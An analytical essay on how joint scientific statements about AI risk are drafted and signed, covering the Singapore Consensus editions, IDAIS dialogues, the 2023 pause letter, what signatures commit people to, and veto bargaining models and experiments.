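# How consensus drafting dilutes and shapes joint scientific statements on AI risk

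## How joint statements on AI risk are written

Since 2023, researchers from rival companies, universities and countries have published joint texts about the risks of artificial intelligence. A joint text is a consensus statement if a named group of people publishes it as their shared view. The groups range from about twenty people to several hundred, and the texts from a single sentence to a book-length report. Critics often complain that the need for agreement waters these texts down. Judging that complaint requires knowing who writes the first version and what happens when somebody objects to it.

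### Five kinds of text

The shortest kind of joint statement is the one-sentence warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise meetings between American and Chinese AI experts, notes that some of the signatories were experts in China. Signatories endorse a text whether or not they helped write it, and most of the hundreds who signed this one could not have helped write so short a sentence.

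A consensus paper is a longer argument that a group publishes in a journal as co-authors. The best-known example is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and 22 others published in *Science* in 2024.

Workshop statements come out of a meeting. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, contains a typical one. The statement is under 500 words long in English, has a Chinese version, and has 19 signatories.

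A research agenda is a long list of problems that a group thinks scientists should work on. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, with editions in 2025 and 2026, is the main international example. Its organisers list the people who took part as contributors, who may not endorse every sentence.

In a chaired assessment, many experts write the text and the chair is responsible for it. A notice at the front of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" and states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the report.

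Some texts fall between these kinds. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) drew on deliberations among more than 100 experts at a conference in California. The conference secretariat then adopted the principles in its own name, so the experts informed the text without having to agree to it.

### The Singapore Consensus, from draft to publication

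The Singapore organisers have described their procedure more fully than most, and have also said why they wanted a joint text. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to plan and write it, told Euronews (2025) that the AI summit in Paris earlier that year had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organisers' web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on which research areas matter. People who set out to show agreement have a motive to leave out their disagreements, though this does not prove that anyone softened the text.

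*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was written. The process began with a planning committee of eight academics, with two each from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and one each from MIT and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The document draws on the first International AI Safety Report, which committee member Bengio had chaired, and on at least thirteen other lists of research priorities, including lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

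The result was a consultation draft, the first full version of the text. The organisers sent it for comment to everyone attending the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including employees of competing AI companies, Chinese and Western academics, and government officials. Participants commented in writing and in person, and several rounds of revision followed. The conference took place on 26 April 2025, and the finished text appeared on 8 May.

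The five writing coordinators included Tegmark, who was also a committee member, and two people who worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency behind the event.

One disagreement is still visible in the published text. The sources used the same technical words in different senses, so Tegmark and colleagues added a glossary and stated that they were not claiming its definitions were better than the alternatives. On most other points, only the outcome is public. Tegmark and colleagues describe the content as points of "broad consensus" but do not say what share of participants had to agree, or whether the absence of a loud objection was enough. IMDA officials later went further in *Strengthening global AI safety*, writing that the document reflects the shared priorities of over 100 experts. The published procedure supports only the weaker claim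 that over 100 people had the chance to comment and that the coordinators judged the result to be widely acceptable.

SCAI describes the text on its page as a "living document" and still invites views on it. People had at least one organised chance to give them, when Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited participants to a workshop in Singapore on "what's working, what's missing" (event notice, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*). The organisers reconvened in May 2026 to update the text, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a larger team.

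| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members (the same 8, plus 6) |
| Writing coordinators | 5 | 7, including 3 lead writers |
| Countries at the meeting | 11 | 13 |
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Publication | 8 May | July |

All eight original committee members were listed under academic affiliations. The six new members included an IMDA official, the heads of two research institutes in Shanghai, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The time between the meeting and publication grew from twelve days to at least six weeks. This left more room for written comments, although the organisers do not say how they used the extra time.

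The two accounts also differ, in a smaller way, on who wrote the first draft. In the 2025 account the committee designed the consultation draft, while in the 2026 account it received the draft along with all the conference participants. Read literally, the 2026 account implies that the writing team wrote the first version. Two of the three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had been coordinators the year before. The wording may be loose. Either way, the 2026 team was revising an existing document, so much of its first draft was already a year old.

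### A statement in a few days: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Each meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brings together a small invited group, largely senior scientists from China and the West, and each has ended with a short statement that the participants sign. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023 with a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

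Participants produce the statements during the meetings. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the host organisation FAR.AI, reports that in Beijing in March 2024 the scientists spent the first day on technical and policy discussions that "culminated in a consensus statement". The statement proposed red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that must never be permitted, and the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that in Venice that September the group worked on its statement during the first half of the event. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the second half and heard the result. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*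 (2026) reports that participants in the London meeting "drafted and signed" the text over three days.

When officials are due the following morning, a group cannot leave a paragraph open for another month of comments. It has to drop the paragraph or find wording that everyone present will accept. A day is also very little time for senior scientists to write a policy text from scratch, so somebody may have arrived with a draft, though no public account confirms this.

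No first-hand account of how an IDAIS group settles its wording seems to be public. The organisers describe discussions and then a statement, but do not say who drafted the text, whether the group voted, or whether anyone declined to sign. It is also unclear whether the wording was always final when the meetings ended. The Oxford group met earlier in October 2023 and its statement came out on the 31st, which left time for editing by email. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses 将, which is closer to "will". It is not known which version the group debated, if either.

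The closest thing to an inside account is the guide by Guest and colleagues. Its third author, Fynn Heide, was the press contact for the Oxford meeting and signed its statement. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, he and Conor McGurk helped develop that first dialogue and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The guide gives general advice, drawn largely from Cold War scientific exchanges and handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, so it shows what one of the organisers thought was good practice in 2023 but not what happened at any particular meeting.

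It advises organisers to hand a deadlocked question to a smaller working group of people who know the subject or who get on well, because a few people may find a position that all the participants can share. Facilitators should point out when people are talking past each other and supply facts that some of them lack. It recommends a mood of joint inquiry and warns against letting the event turn into a negotiation. Organisers should also bring concrete policy proposals for discussion, while leaving participants enough room to shape the outcome that they feel they are "co-creating" it.

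### The pull of the first draft

Both procedures give considerable influence to the core drafters, the few people who write the first version and decide how to answer comments on it. Proposing a replacement for a sentence is easier than adding a missing subject, which requires a commenter to write the passage and persuade the core drafters to make room for it before the deadline. Most comments will therefore tend to concern what is already in the draft, and its topics and headings will tend to survive even when many of its sentences are replaced.

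That is an argument from incentives, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in texts on AI risk. The two Singapore editions offer some indirect evidence. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann kept all fifteen glossary entries from 2025, with the definitions unchanged, and added one. They also repeated, almost word for word, a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, rival manufacturers that share safety information. In an adjacent sentence, the areas suited to cooperation still "span sections 1-3 of this report". Those sections were the entire body of the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition has a fourth, on societal resilience, which took over material on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem from section 3. Somebody may have considered the range and decided to keep it, but an oversight seems more likely, even though more than 100 people had the chance to comment.

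The fourth section is also the best counterevidence. Resilience was a subsection in 2025, and the writers say they made it a full section because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. So the frame of a draft can change, at least between editions and in response to events. The passages that stayed the same are also hard to interpret, since a definition might survive two years of comments because commenters rarely touch existing text, or because nearly everyone thought it was fine.

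The comparable evidence for IDAIS is weaker. The guide by Guest and colleagues proposes licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release, tracking of computing clusters and better monitoring of incidents. The Oxford statement, which bears the same date, asks for mandatory registration of powerful models, independent audits, monitoring of large data centres and tracking of incidents. The organisers may have written the list for the scientists to sign, but the participants could also have brought the same ideas themselves, since Guest and colleagues took their proposals from papers by leading figures in the field.

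Being mentioned in the draft can bring a research field funding as well as attention. At the 2026 Singapore meeting, the country's digital minister welcomed offers of funding for research projects "prioritised through the Consensus" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Participants therefore have a practical reason to ask for a line about their field if the consultation draft omits it.

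### What the public record contains

Outsiders can read the published versions, the organisers' descriptions of their procedures, and whatever the organisers choose to tell journalists. The drafts and the comments on them are mostly private. Outsiders sometimes have to guess even the basic procedure. For example, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes the interim version of the International AI Safety Report only as "apparently developed by consensus".

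Much of this privacy is deliberate. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. People speak more freely that way, and a useful proposal does not become controversial because of who made it. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, applied the rule to a workshop it co-hosted in Singapore in December 2024, and cautioned that the published summary reflected "some common views" and did not mean that participants endorsed all of it. The guide acknowledges that secrecy also has drawbacks. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, let journalists in, and believed that their presence kept the recommendations from looking like the work of "a secretive meeting".

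The closed drafting record makes omissions especially hard to interpret. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, for example, leaves out research on AI policy. Company employees or government officials may have insisted on cutting it, or the eight committee members may have excluded it from the scope before anyone else saw a draft. The published text would look the same either way, so only the consultation draft, or the word of someone who had read it, could settle which happened.

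## What a signature commits a scientist to

Organisers who call a text a consensus seldom specify what kind of agreement they mean. The word can describe at least four situations:

- everyone in the group believes every claim in the text;
- everyone accepts the text as the group's position, whatever they privately think;
- nobody objects strongly enough to leave;
- the organisers judge that most people agree.

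Suppose twenty scientists discuss a draft, and three think one sentence exaggerates the danger of AI-designed viruses. If consensus means shared belief, the group doesn't have it. If it means acceptance, the group has it as soon as the three agree to let the sentence stand. If it means only that nobody leaves, the three may have argued against the sentence to the end and then signed anyway. If the organisers' judgement is enough, they can declare consensus with seventeen in agreement, and the other three may be listed as participants while still objecting. Outsiders would see the same text and the same twenty names in the last three cases.

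The Singapore Consensus fits the fourth description best, because its organisers judged which points had broad support. The IDAIS statements fit the second or the third, since each signatory at least let their name appear.

### Accepting a text without believing it

A scientist's signature is better evidence that they accept a statement than that they believe it. Accepting a statement means treating it as settled for some purpose, as a defence lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Signing is a decision, and people can decide to accept something but usually cannot decide to believe it.

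According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group believes a claim when its members jointly accept it. Each member openly shows the others that they are ready to let the claim stand as the group's view, and everyone knows that the others have done the same. The members are then jointly committed to upholding the claim as a body, even if none of them privately believes it, and no member can cancel that commitment alone. A member may still say "personally, I have doubts", but contradicting the group without such a preface gives the others a reason to complain.

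Gilbert thinks such commitments form very easily. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen, in a reply to Gilbert, discusses an example in which one person says "What a lovely day!", another answers "Yes, indeed!", and the two now have a collective belief about the weather. Gilbert infers that scientists must form many collective beliefs as they talk about their work. Andersen (2017) agrees that if collective beliefs play this role in everyday life, they must play a role in science too.

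If minimal agreement is enough to create a joint commitment, one could form in a conference session when a speaker proposes a sentence and the others nod. But people nod for many reasons, including politeness and wanting the session to end, so an outsider can learn little from such a commitment about what anyone thinks.

The account fits a small meeting better than an open letter. Participants at an IDAIS meeting discuss a text together and can see one another accept it, while someone who signs a letter online usually deals only with the organisers. Gilbert allows for joint commitments among large numbers of strangers, so the signatories of an open letter might have one. But it is harder to believe that they owe each other anything, because a person who signs a petition and later changes their mind would not normally ask the other signatories for permission to say so.

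### Experts who mask disagreement

Joint acceptance lets experts present a united front. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, examined a panel of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The members disagreed about how much genetic harm radiation would do but agreed on a limit to recommend. As Beatty tells it, the panel had to weigh reaching consensus against accurately reporting how much its members disagreed, and concerns about credibility and authority influenced the outcome.

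Officials and the public cannot check the genetics themselves, so they treat agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right. The experts know this and expect to lose authority if they argue in public, so they have a reason to endorse a common position that several of them would not defend on their own. Readers are mistaken to take the panel's unity as evidence for its conclusion, because some of that unity came from the experts' wish to be believed.

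A panel could reply that it wasn't asked to survey its members' opinions. An agency that regulates X-ray machines, for example, needs one number. Experts' disagreements about a mechanism may not affect the recommendation, and listing them might mostly help people who want to ignore it. Cabinets and courts also present a single position, which deceives nobody who knows the convention.

This reply works well when a group has to settle a practical question. It is weaker when the group publishes a text to show that experts agree, as the Singapore organisers did, because the extent of their agreement is then part of what readers are meant to learn. The same is true of a one-sentence warning, since readers learn much more from the names than from the sentence.

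Beatty later took a middle position. In a 2010 article, he and the political theorist Alfred Moore argued that scientists can speak as a group without being unanimous. The group states a position that everyone is willing to let stand after a proper discussion, and reports that a minority still disagrees. Beatty and Moore thought a persistent minority could even strengthen the group's authority, since it shows that somebody tested the majority's arguments.

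### Authors, signatories, contributors and advisers

A name can appear on a text in several roles, and the roles differ in how much the person has publicly accepted.

| Role | Example | What the person has accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author of a journal article | The 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks | The final text |
| Co-author with a disclaimer | The 2024 Carnegie paper on scientific assessments | The paper in general, but not every point |
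| Signatory | IDAIS statements | The text as worded |
| Contributor | The Singapore Consensus | A place on the list of people who took part |
| Adviser | The International AI Safety Report | A request for comments |

Scientific journals generally expect every co-author to approve the final manuscript, but policy papers can be less strict. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point", citing the large number of authors. The paper, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has 24 authors, including two lead authors who contributed equally and two "core contributors" who helped convene the workshop behind it.

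The disclaimer matters because the recommendations are contestable. Pouget and colleagues propose that the United Nations run a broad assessment of AI with governments closely involved, and that a separate body led by independent scientists report every year on the risks of advanced AI. They also name three possible hosts for the annual report. A reader cannot tell whether all 24 authors favour having two reports, or whether some would have preferred a single UN report but did not insist on it.

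Both editions of the Singapore Consensus carry a disclaimer that contributors express their views "in their individual capacities", and that these views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. This protects employers. Google DeepMind, for example, does not endorse a research agenda just because some of its employees attended a conference about it. Readers cannot tell from the disclaimer whether those employees agree with the text.

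In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann nevertheless welcome "a high level of expert agreement" across companies, countries and institutions. This is fair if it means that experts from many companies agree, but readers could easily take it to mean that the companies agree, which the disclaimer rules out.

The organisers still print an affiliation beside each name, since it helps readers see why the person's view might matter. The listed affiliation can change. Max Tegmark appeared under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he chairs, in 2026. Dan Hendrycks appeared under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and then under the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Disclaimers of this kind probably let many people take part who otherwise could not, since a civil servant or company researcher might well decline if they had to clear every sentence with their employer.

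Advisers commit themselves to the least. Pouget and colleagues describe the advisory system for the 2024 interim International AI Safety Report. Representatives of thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations could comment on the text and submit dissenting views, and a separate group of senior advisers came from universities, companies, civil society and government bodies. The British government had given the chair full editorial control, so he could accept or reject their advice. An adviser's name shows that the writers had access to that person's opinion, but not what the opinion was.

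### Why people signed the pause letter

Signatories accept more than contributors do, at least formally. The best evidence of what they actually think comes from an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had done so.

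Struckman and Kupiec did the study for a university course while they were students at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, some through online questionnaires, and they spoke to 21 people. The interviewees included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives from five continents. All of them read and approved the paper's account of their views.

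Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the pause would happen when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. A few signed despite rejecting most of the letter. Among the computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

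The letter's signatories disagreed widely about the pause itself. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought that stepping back for a while would be particularly wise. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but he did want regulators to be able to inspect how companies trained their models. James Koppel, a software researcher, wanted far more than the letter requested. He thought that nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity.

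Some signatories hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down, since no company would want to do so alone. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Their concerns included misinformation, fraud, job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the treatment of poorly paid workers who label training data. But they agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and that the free market could not be left to deal with it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, explained that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up."

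The sample is too small and unrepresentative to show how common any of these views were. Three-quarters of the emails produced nothing, and people with complicated reasons may have been more eager to talk than people who simply agreed with the letter. The interviews also followed weeks of public criticism, which may have encouraged some signatories to distance themselves from the letter. Still, a few cases like Vardi's are enough to refute the assumption that everyone who signs a text agrees with it, and a signature alone doesn't show whether the signatory endorsed every line.

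The study also gives a reason to be careful when counting names. Baeza-Yates signed partly because the main signatories gave the letter a chance of making a public impact. Agreement among a hundred experts would be strong evidence if each had examined the question separately, but weaker if many signed because famous people already had. The signatories may also have changed their minds since the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was a few weeks old.

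### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, some because ecosystems depend on them, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law. People can also agree on an abstract principle, such as free speech, and disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Sunstein defended these agreements because they let people with deep differences act together without first settling who is right, but they give little guidance when a new question comes up.

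The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI expresses agreement on an abstract claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it without having to agree with each other, or with anyone else, about what their companies should do.

The same organiser, the Center for AI Safety, published a much more pointed text on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In three sentences, the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to court investors, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The website listed about ninety names at first and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness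 as it Goes Public*.

The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, has described its role in two ways. It wrote in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that it had led the statement. Anyone can sign by entering a name and an email address in a form on the website, but people who sign this way cannot change the wording.

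The coalition was unusual. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as including safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want people to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that its members "disagree on almost everything". *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) looks at what some of them had written elsewhere. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement, worried that Anthropic would use regulation to lock its competitors into safety requirements. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of that movement, also signed, as did the researcher Gary Marcus, who said that his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. These are only a few of more than a thousand signatories, but they show that the signatories did not all sign for the same reasons.

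The wording lets people who disagree about the danger sign the same statement. Its first sentence attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic and then accuses the company of ignoring it. Someone who believes the warning can sign because they think Anthropic is being reckless, while someone who finds it exaggerated can sign because they think the company is being hypocritical. As in Sunstein's examples, they reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

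The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers two nearly opposite complaints. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, while Verdon complains that the company wants safety rules that would hold back its rivals. Both could be true of different bills. But two people who sign the phrase with these different complaints in mind do not agree about what the company did wrong. This makes the phrase a case of open wording, whether or not the drafters intended it.

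The statement is therefore an incompletely theorised agreement about one company, and at least one of its phrases is ambiguous. Citing the thousand signatures in support of a stricter safety law would be a mistake, because Verdon and others might well oppose one.

It would be just as wrong to read a view about Anthropic into the Singapore Consensus. At least five signers of the November statement, including Tegmark, Hendrycks and Stephen Casper, appear in the 2026 edition, published in July. Casper and Mindermann list two Anthropic employees there as contributors. None of the five had to change their mind between July and November, because a person can think that harder tests of AI's hacking abilities deserve funding and hold any opinion about which companies are safe.

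Dellinger considers the November statement so vague that almost anyone could sign it. That seems too harsh, because the statement names a company and accuses it of things it could dispute, and some sympathetic people refused to sign. Hendrycks wrote that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or damaging relationships. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody else can check because he did not name the groups. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of AI models that anyone can download, publicly explained why he did not sign. He believed that Anthropic was seeking power, but he found the statement "too strong for my taste."

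## The veto held by each signatory

A signatory has a veto if they can keep a sentence out of a joint text by objecting to it or by threatening to withdraw their name. An objection alone works only if the group accepts it as decisive, as under a unanimity rule, where the group publishes nothing that any member rejects. A threat to withdraw can work under any rules, because organisers cannot honestly print the name of a scientist who refuses to sign.

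The published accounts of the IDAIS meetings and of the Singapore Consensus, including the one by Casper and Mindermann, do not mention a formal right to block a sentence. If anyone kept a sentence out, they probably relied on the drafters' wish to avoid objections, or on the value of their signature to the statement.

### How a threat to withdraw works

Suppose a group is drafting a sentence that asks AI companies to give outside testers eight weeks with each new model before releasing it. Carla, who works for one of those companies, thinks eight weeks is far too long. The group has no unanimity rule, so the organisers could overrule her. But she says she will take her name off the statement unless they shorten the period. They now have to either weaken the sentence or lose her signature.

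The organisers should give way if the probability that Carla would really leave (p), multiplied by how much they would lose without her name (L), is greater than the extra value they place on the stronger wording (G). If L is 10 and G is 4, they should give way if they think the chance that she will leave is above 40%. If G is still 4 but L is only 3, they should keep the stronger wording even if they are certain to lose her.

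L is large when a signatory is famous or hard to replace. The 2026 Singapore list has one person each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei. Without the OpenAI employee, the organisers could not have listed OpenAI, but few readers would have noticed if one of the five people from the National University of Singapore had dropped out. Someone who signs an open letter through a website has almost no bargaining power unless journalists would mention their name.

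A close deadline makes L larger. With a month to go, the organisers could invite another scientist from the same company or country, or look for wording that Carla likes as much as everyone else does. They have no time for either on the night before publication. The deadline also puts pressure on Carla if she wants the statement to appear and fears that leaving would stop it, so the advantage goes to whichever side would mind less if there were no statement.

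Carla's threat also has to be believable. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can gain strength from being unable to concede. The organisers can try to persuade Carla if she merely dislikes the sentence, but if her employer has forbidden her to sign anything that mentions eight weeks, arguing with her is pointless and p is close to 1.

A signatory may not need to object to a sentence to keep it out of a joint statement. If the core drafters can guess that the only scientist from a certain country would refuse the sentence, they may leave it out of the consultation draft. That scientist would then have influenced the text, perhaps without knowing it.

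### Three signatories and one sentence

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In his theory, a group can make only the changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. For a proposed sentence in a joint text, the status quo is having no sentence on the subject.

Suppose Carla has two colleagues, Ana and Boris. Ana wants outside testers to have twelve weeks, Boris wants eight and Carla wants two. Leaving the sentence out counts as asking for zero weeks, and of any two options, each person prefers the one closer to their own number.

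| | Preferred period | Accepts any period shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Boris | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Carla | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

If two votes are enough, any period shorter than sixteen weeks can pass, because Ana and Boris both prefer it to having no statement. If all three must agree, the period has to be shorter than four weeks. The group could therefore request three weeks even though two of its three members wanted at least eight. Within that limit, the length can still depend on who writes the first draft, since Ana would probably propose three weeks and Carla two.

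Adding a fourth signatory, Dana, who wants six weeks and accepts anything shorter than twelve, would change nothing, because Carla already rules out everything that Dana would reject. If the fourth signatory were instead Emil, who wants one week, the ceiling would fall from four weeks to two. If the fourth signatory thought that outside testing does more harm than good, no version of the sentence could pass.

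Tsebelis drew the same general conclusion about governments. Adding a veto player never enlarges the set of possible changes, and shrinks it only if the new player's views lie outside the range of the others' views. Twenty scientists who think alike may therefore find it easier to agree on a strong sentence than three who don't. Organisers who seek signatories from rival companies and countries are seeking people whose views lie outside that range, even if unintentionally.

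The example assumes that nobody changes their mind. In a real discussion, Ana might explain that a proper test for biological weapons risks takes six weeks, and Carla might accept this and change her number.

### The price of requiring everyone's consent

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of what a group gains and loses from a unanimity rule. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes they would be on. Raising the required majority reduces the harm this person can expect from decisions against their interests, and unanimity eliminates it. But decisions also take more time and effort, because each extra person whose consent is necessary can hold out for a concession. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a sensible person would often accept some risk of losing a vote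 so that the group could make decisions.

Scientists who lose a vote on the wording of a joint statement are harmed if their names appear under a claim they reject. They can avoid this by withdrawing their signatures, which is much easier than it is for citizens who lose a vote to leave their country. A formal unanimity rule is therefore less necessary for a joint statement than for a constitution, as long as every signatory sees the final wording before publication.

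If signatories could bargain without any difficulty, requiring unanimity would not block any change that did more good than harm, because the winners could compensate the losers. In a joint text, the compensation is usually another sentence. Carla might accept eight weeks of testing if the statement also asked governments to protect the companies' trade secrets. But such trades take time to find, and every signatory has a reason to overstate how much they dislike a sentence.

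The number of signatories also matters. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) gives a simple model in which N parties each decide whether to use a veto. Vetoing guarantees a party a private gain, s. Holding back gives it a larger benefit, b, but only if all the others hold back too. A party that expects each of the others to hold back with probability q should do the same only if b × qᴺ⁻¹ ≥ s.

If the shared benefit is ten times the private gain, holding back is worthwhile in a group of three when each of the others has at least about a 32% chance of doing so. In a group of twenty, that chance must be at least about 89%. With 29 parties and even odds that each holds back, the shared benefit would have to be about 270 million times the private gain. That figure should not be applied to a real meeting, because the calculation treats the parties' decisions as independent. *How to Agree Without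 Agreeing* notes that communication could change the result, and scientists at a meeting can see whether the others are being reasonable.

People may also be more agreeable when everyone has a veto, because nobody wants to be the person who sank the statement. Determining which tendency is stronger requires evidence as well as theory.

### Experiments on majority and unanimity

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that requiring unanimity led some people to vote against their own evidence. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars their group had, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each person drew a ball that gave them a 70% reliable clue, then voted. When a conviction required every vote, many people voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence.

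Dropping a lone objection can be reasonable. When a verdict must be unanimous, a juror's vote to convict changes the result only if all the others are also voting to convict, in which case their evidence probably points to guilt. A scientist who is the last to object to a sentence may similarly reason that nineteen colleagues must know something. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries, although theorists had predicted that this behaviour would lead them to convict more. A rule that makes conviction harder also tends to let more guilty defendants go, much as a group that needs every member's agreement may leave out a correct warning.

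Jurors in this experiment all wanted the right answer, but scientists from rival companies may also want different things, so experiments on dividing money are relevant. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) asked 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. Each round, the computer picked one player's proposal, and the group's votes on it decided whether it passed. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes to pass in half the sessions and all three in the other half.

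First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap exists because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual players also rejected low offers more often under unanimity. When an offer was worth only about as much as a player could expect from waiting, around 30% of the money, players rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Above that level, they accepted about 90% of offers under either rule.

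Miller and Vanberg think players under majority rule feared being left out. By the last ten periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under that rule gave one player nothing, so refusing a mediocre offer was risky. Under unanimity nobody could be left out, and nearly every proposal gave each player at least 30%. Unanimity therefore protected the players and slowed agreement, as Buchanan and Tullock had expected.

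A later experiment comes closer to the case of the hard-to-replace signatory. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017), groups of three divided 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one in three chance of ending, in which case each player received a fallback payment. The fallbacks were equal in some games and very unequal in others.

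| Players' fallback payments | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% |

Under unanimity, players with the largest fallbacks got the best offers. When the fallbacks were 0, 20 and 40 tokens, the average offers were 20, 29 and 42, respectively. Under majority rule, the player with the largest fallback was more likely to get nothing, because the others could keep more by making a deal without them.

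The force of a signatory's threat to withdraw from a joint statement depends on how important she is to the statement. If the organisers can easily publish without her, she is like a player under majority rule and risks being left out while the sentence she objects to stays in the text. If the statement would be worthless without her, she is in effect playing under unanimity, whatever the official rule is. In that case, a signatory who would be quite happy with no statement at all is in the strongest position.

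People also used their vetoes when doing so hurt them. Miller and colleagues found that players with a fallback of zero lost substantially, on average, when they alone rejected a proposal. So a threat to veto can be believable even if carrying it out would be a mistake.

In *Veto power in committees*, an experiment by John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter, only one player had a veto. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the veto player was. This is perhaps the closest laboratory equivalent to a group with one irreplaceable signatory.

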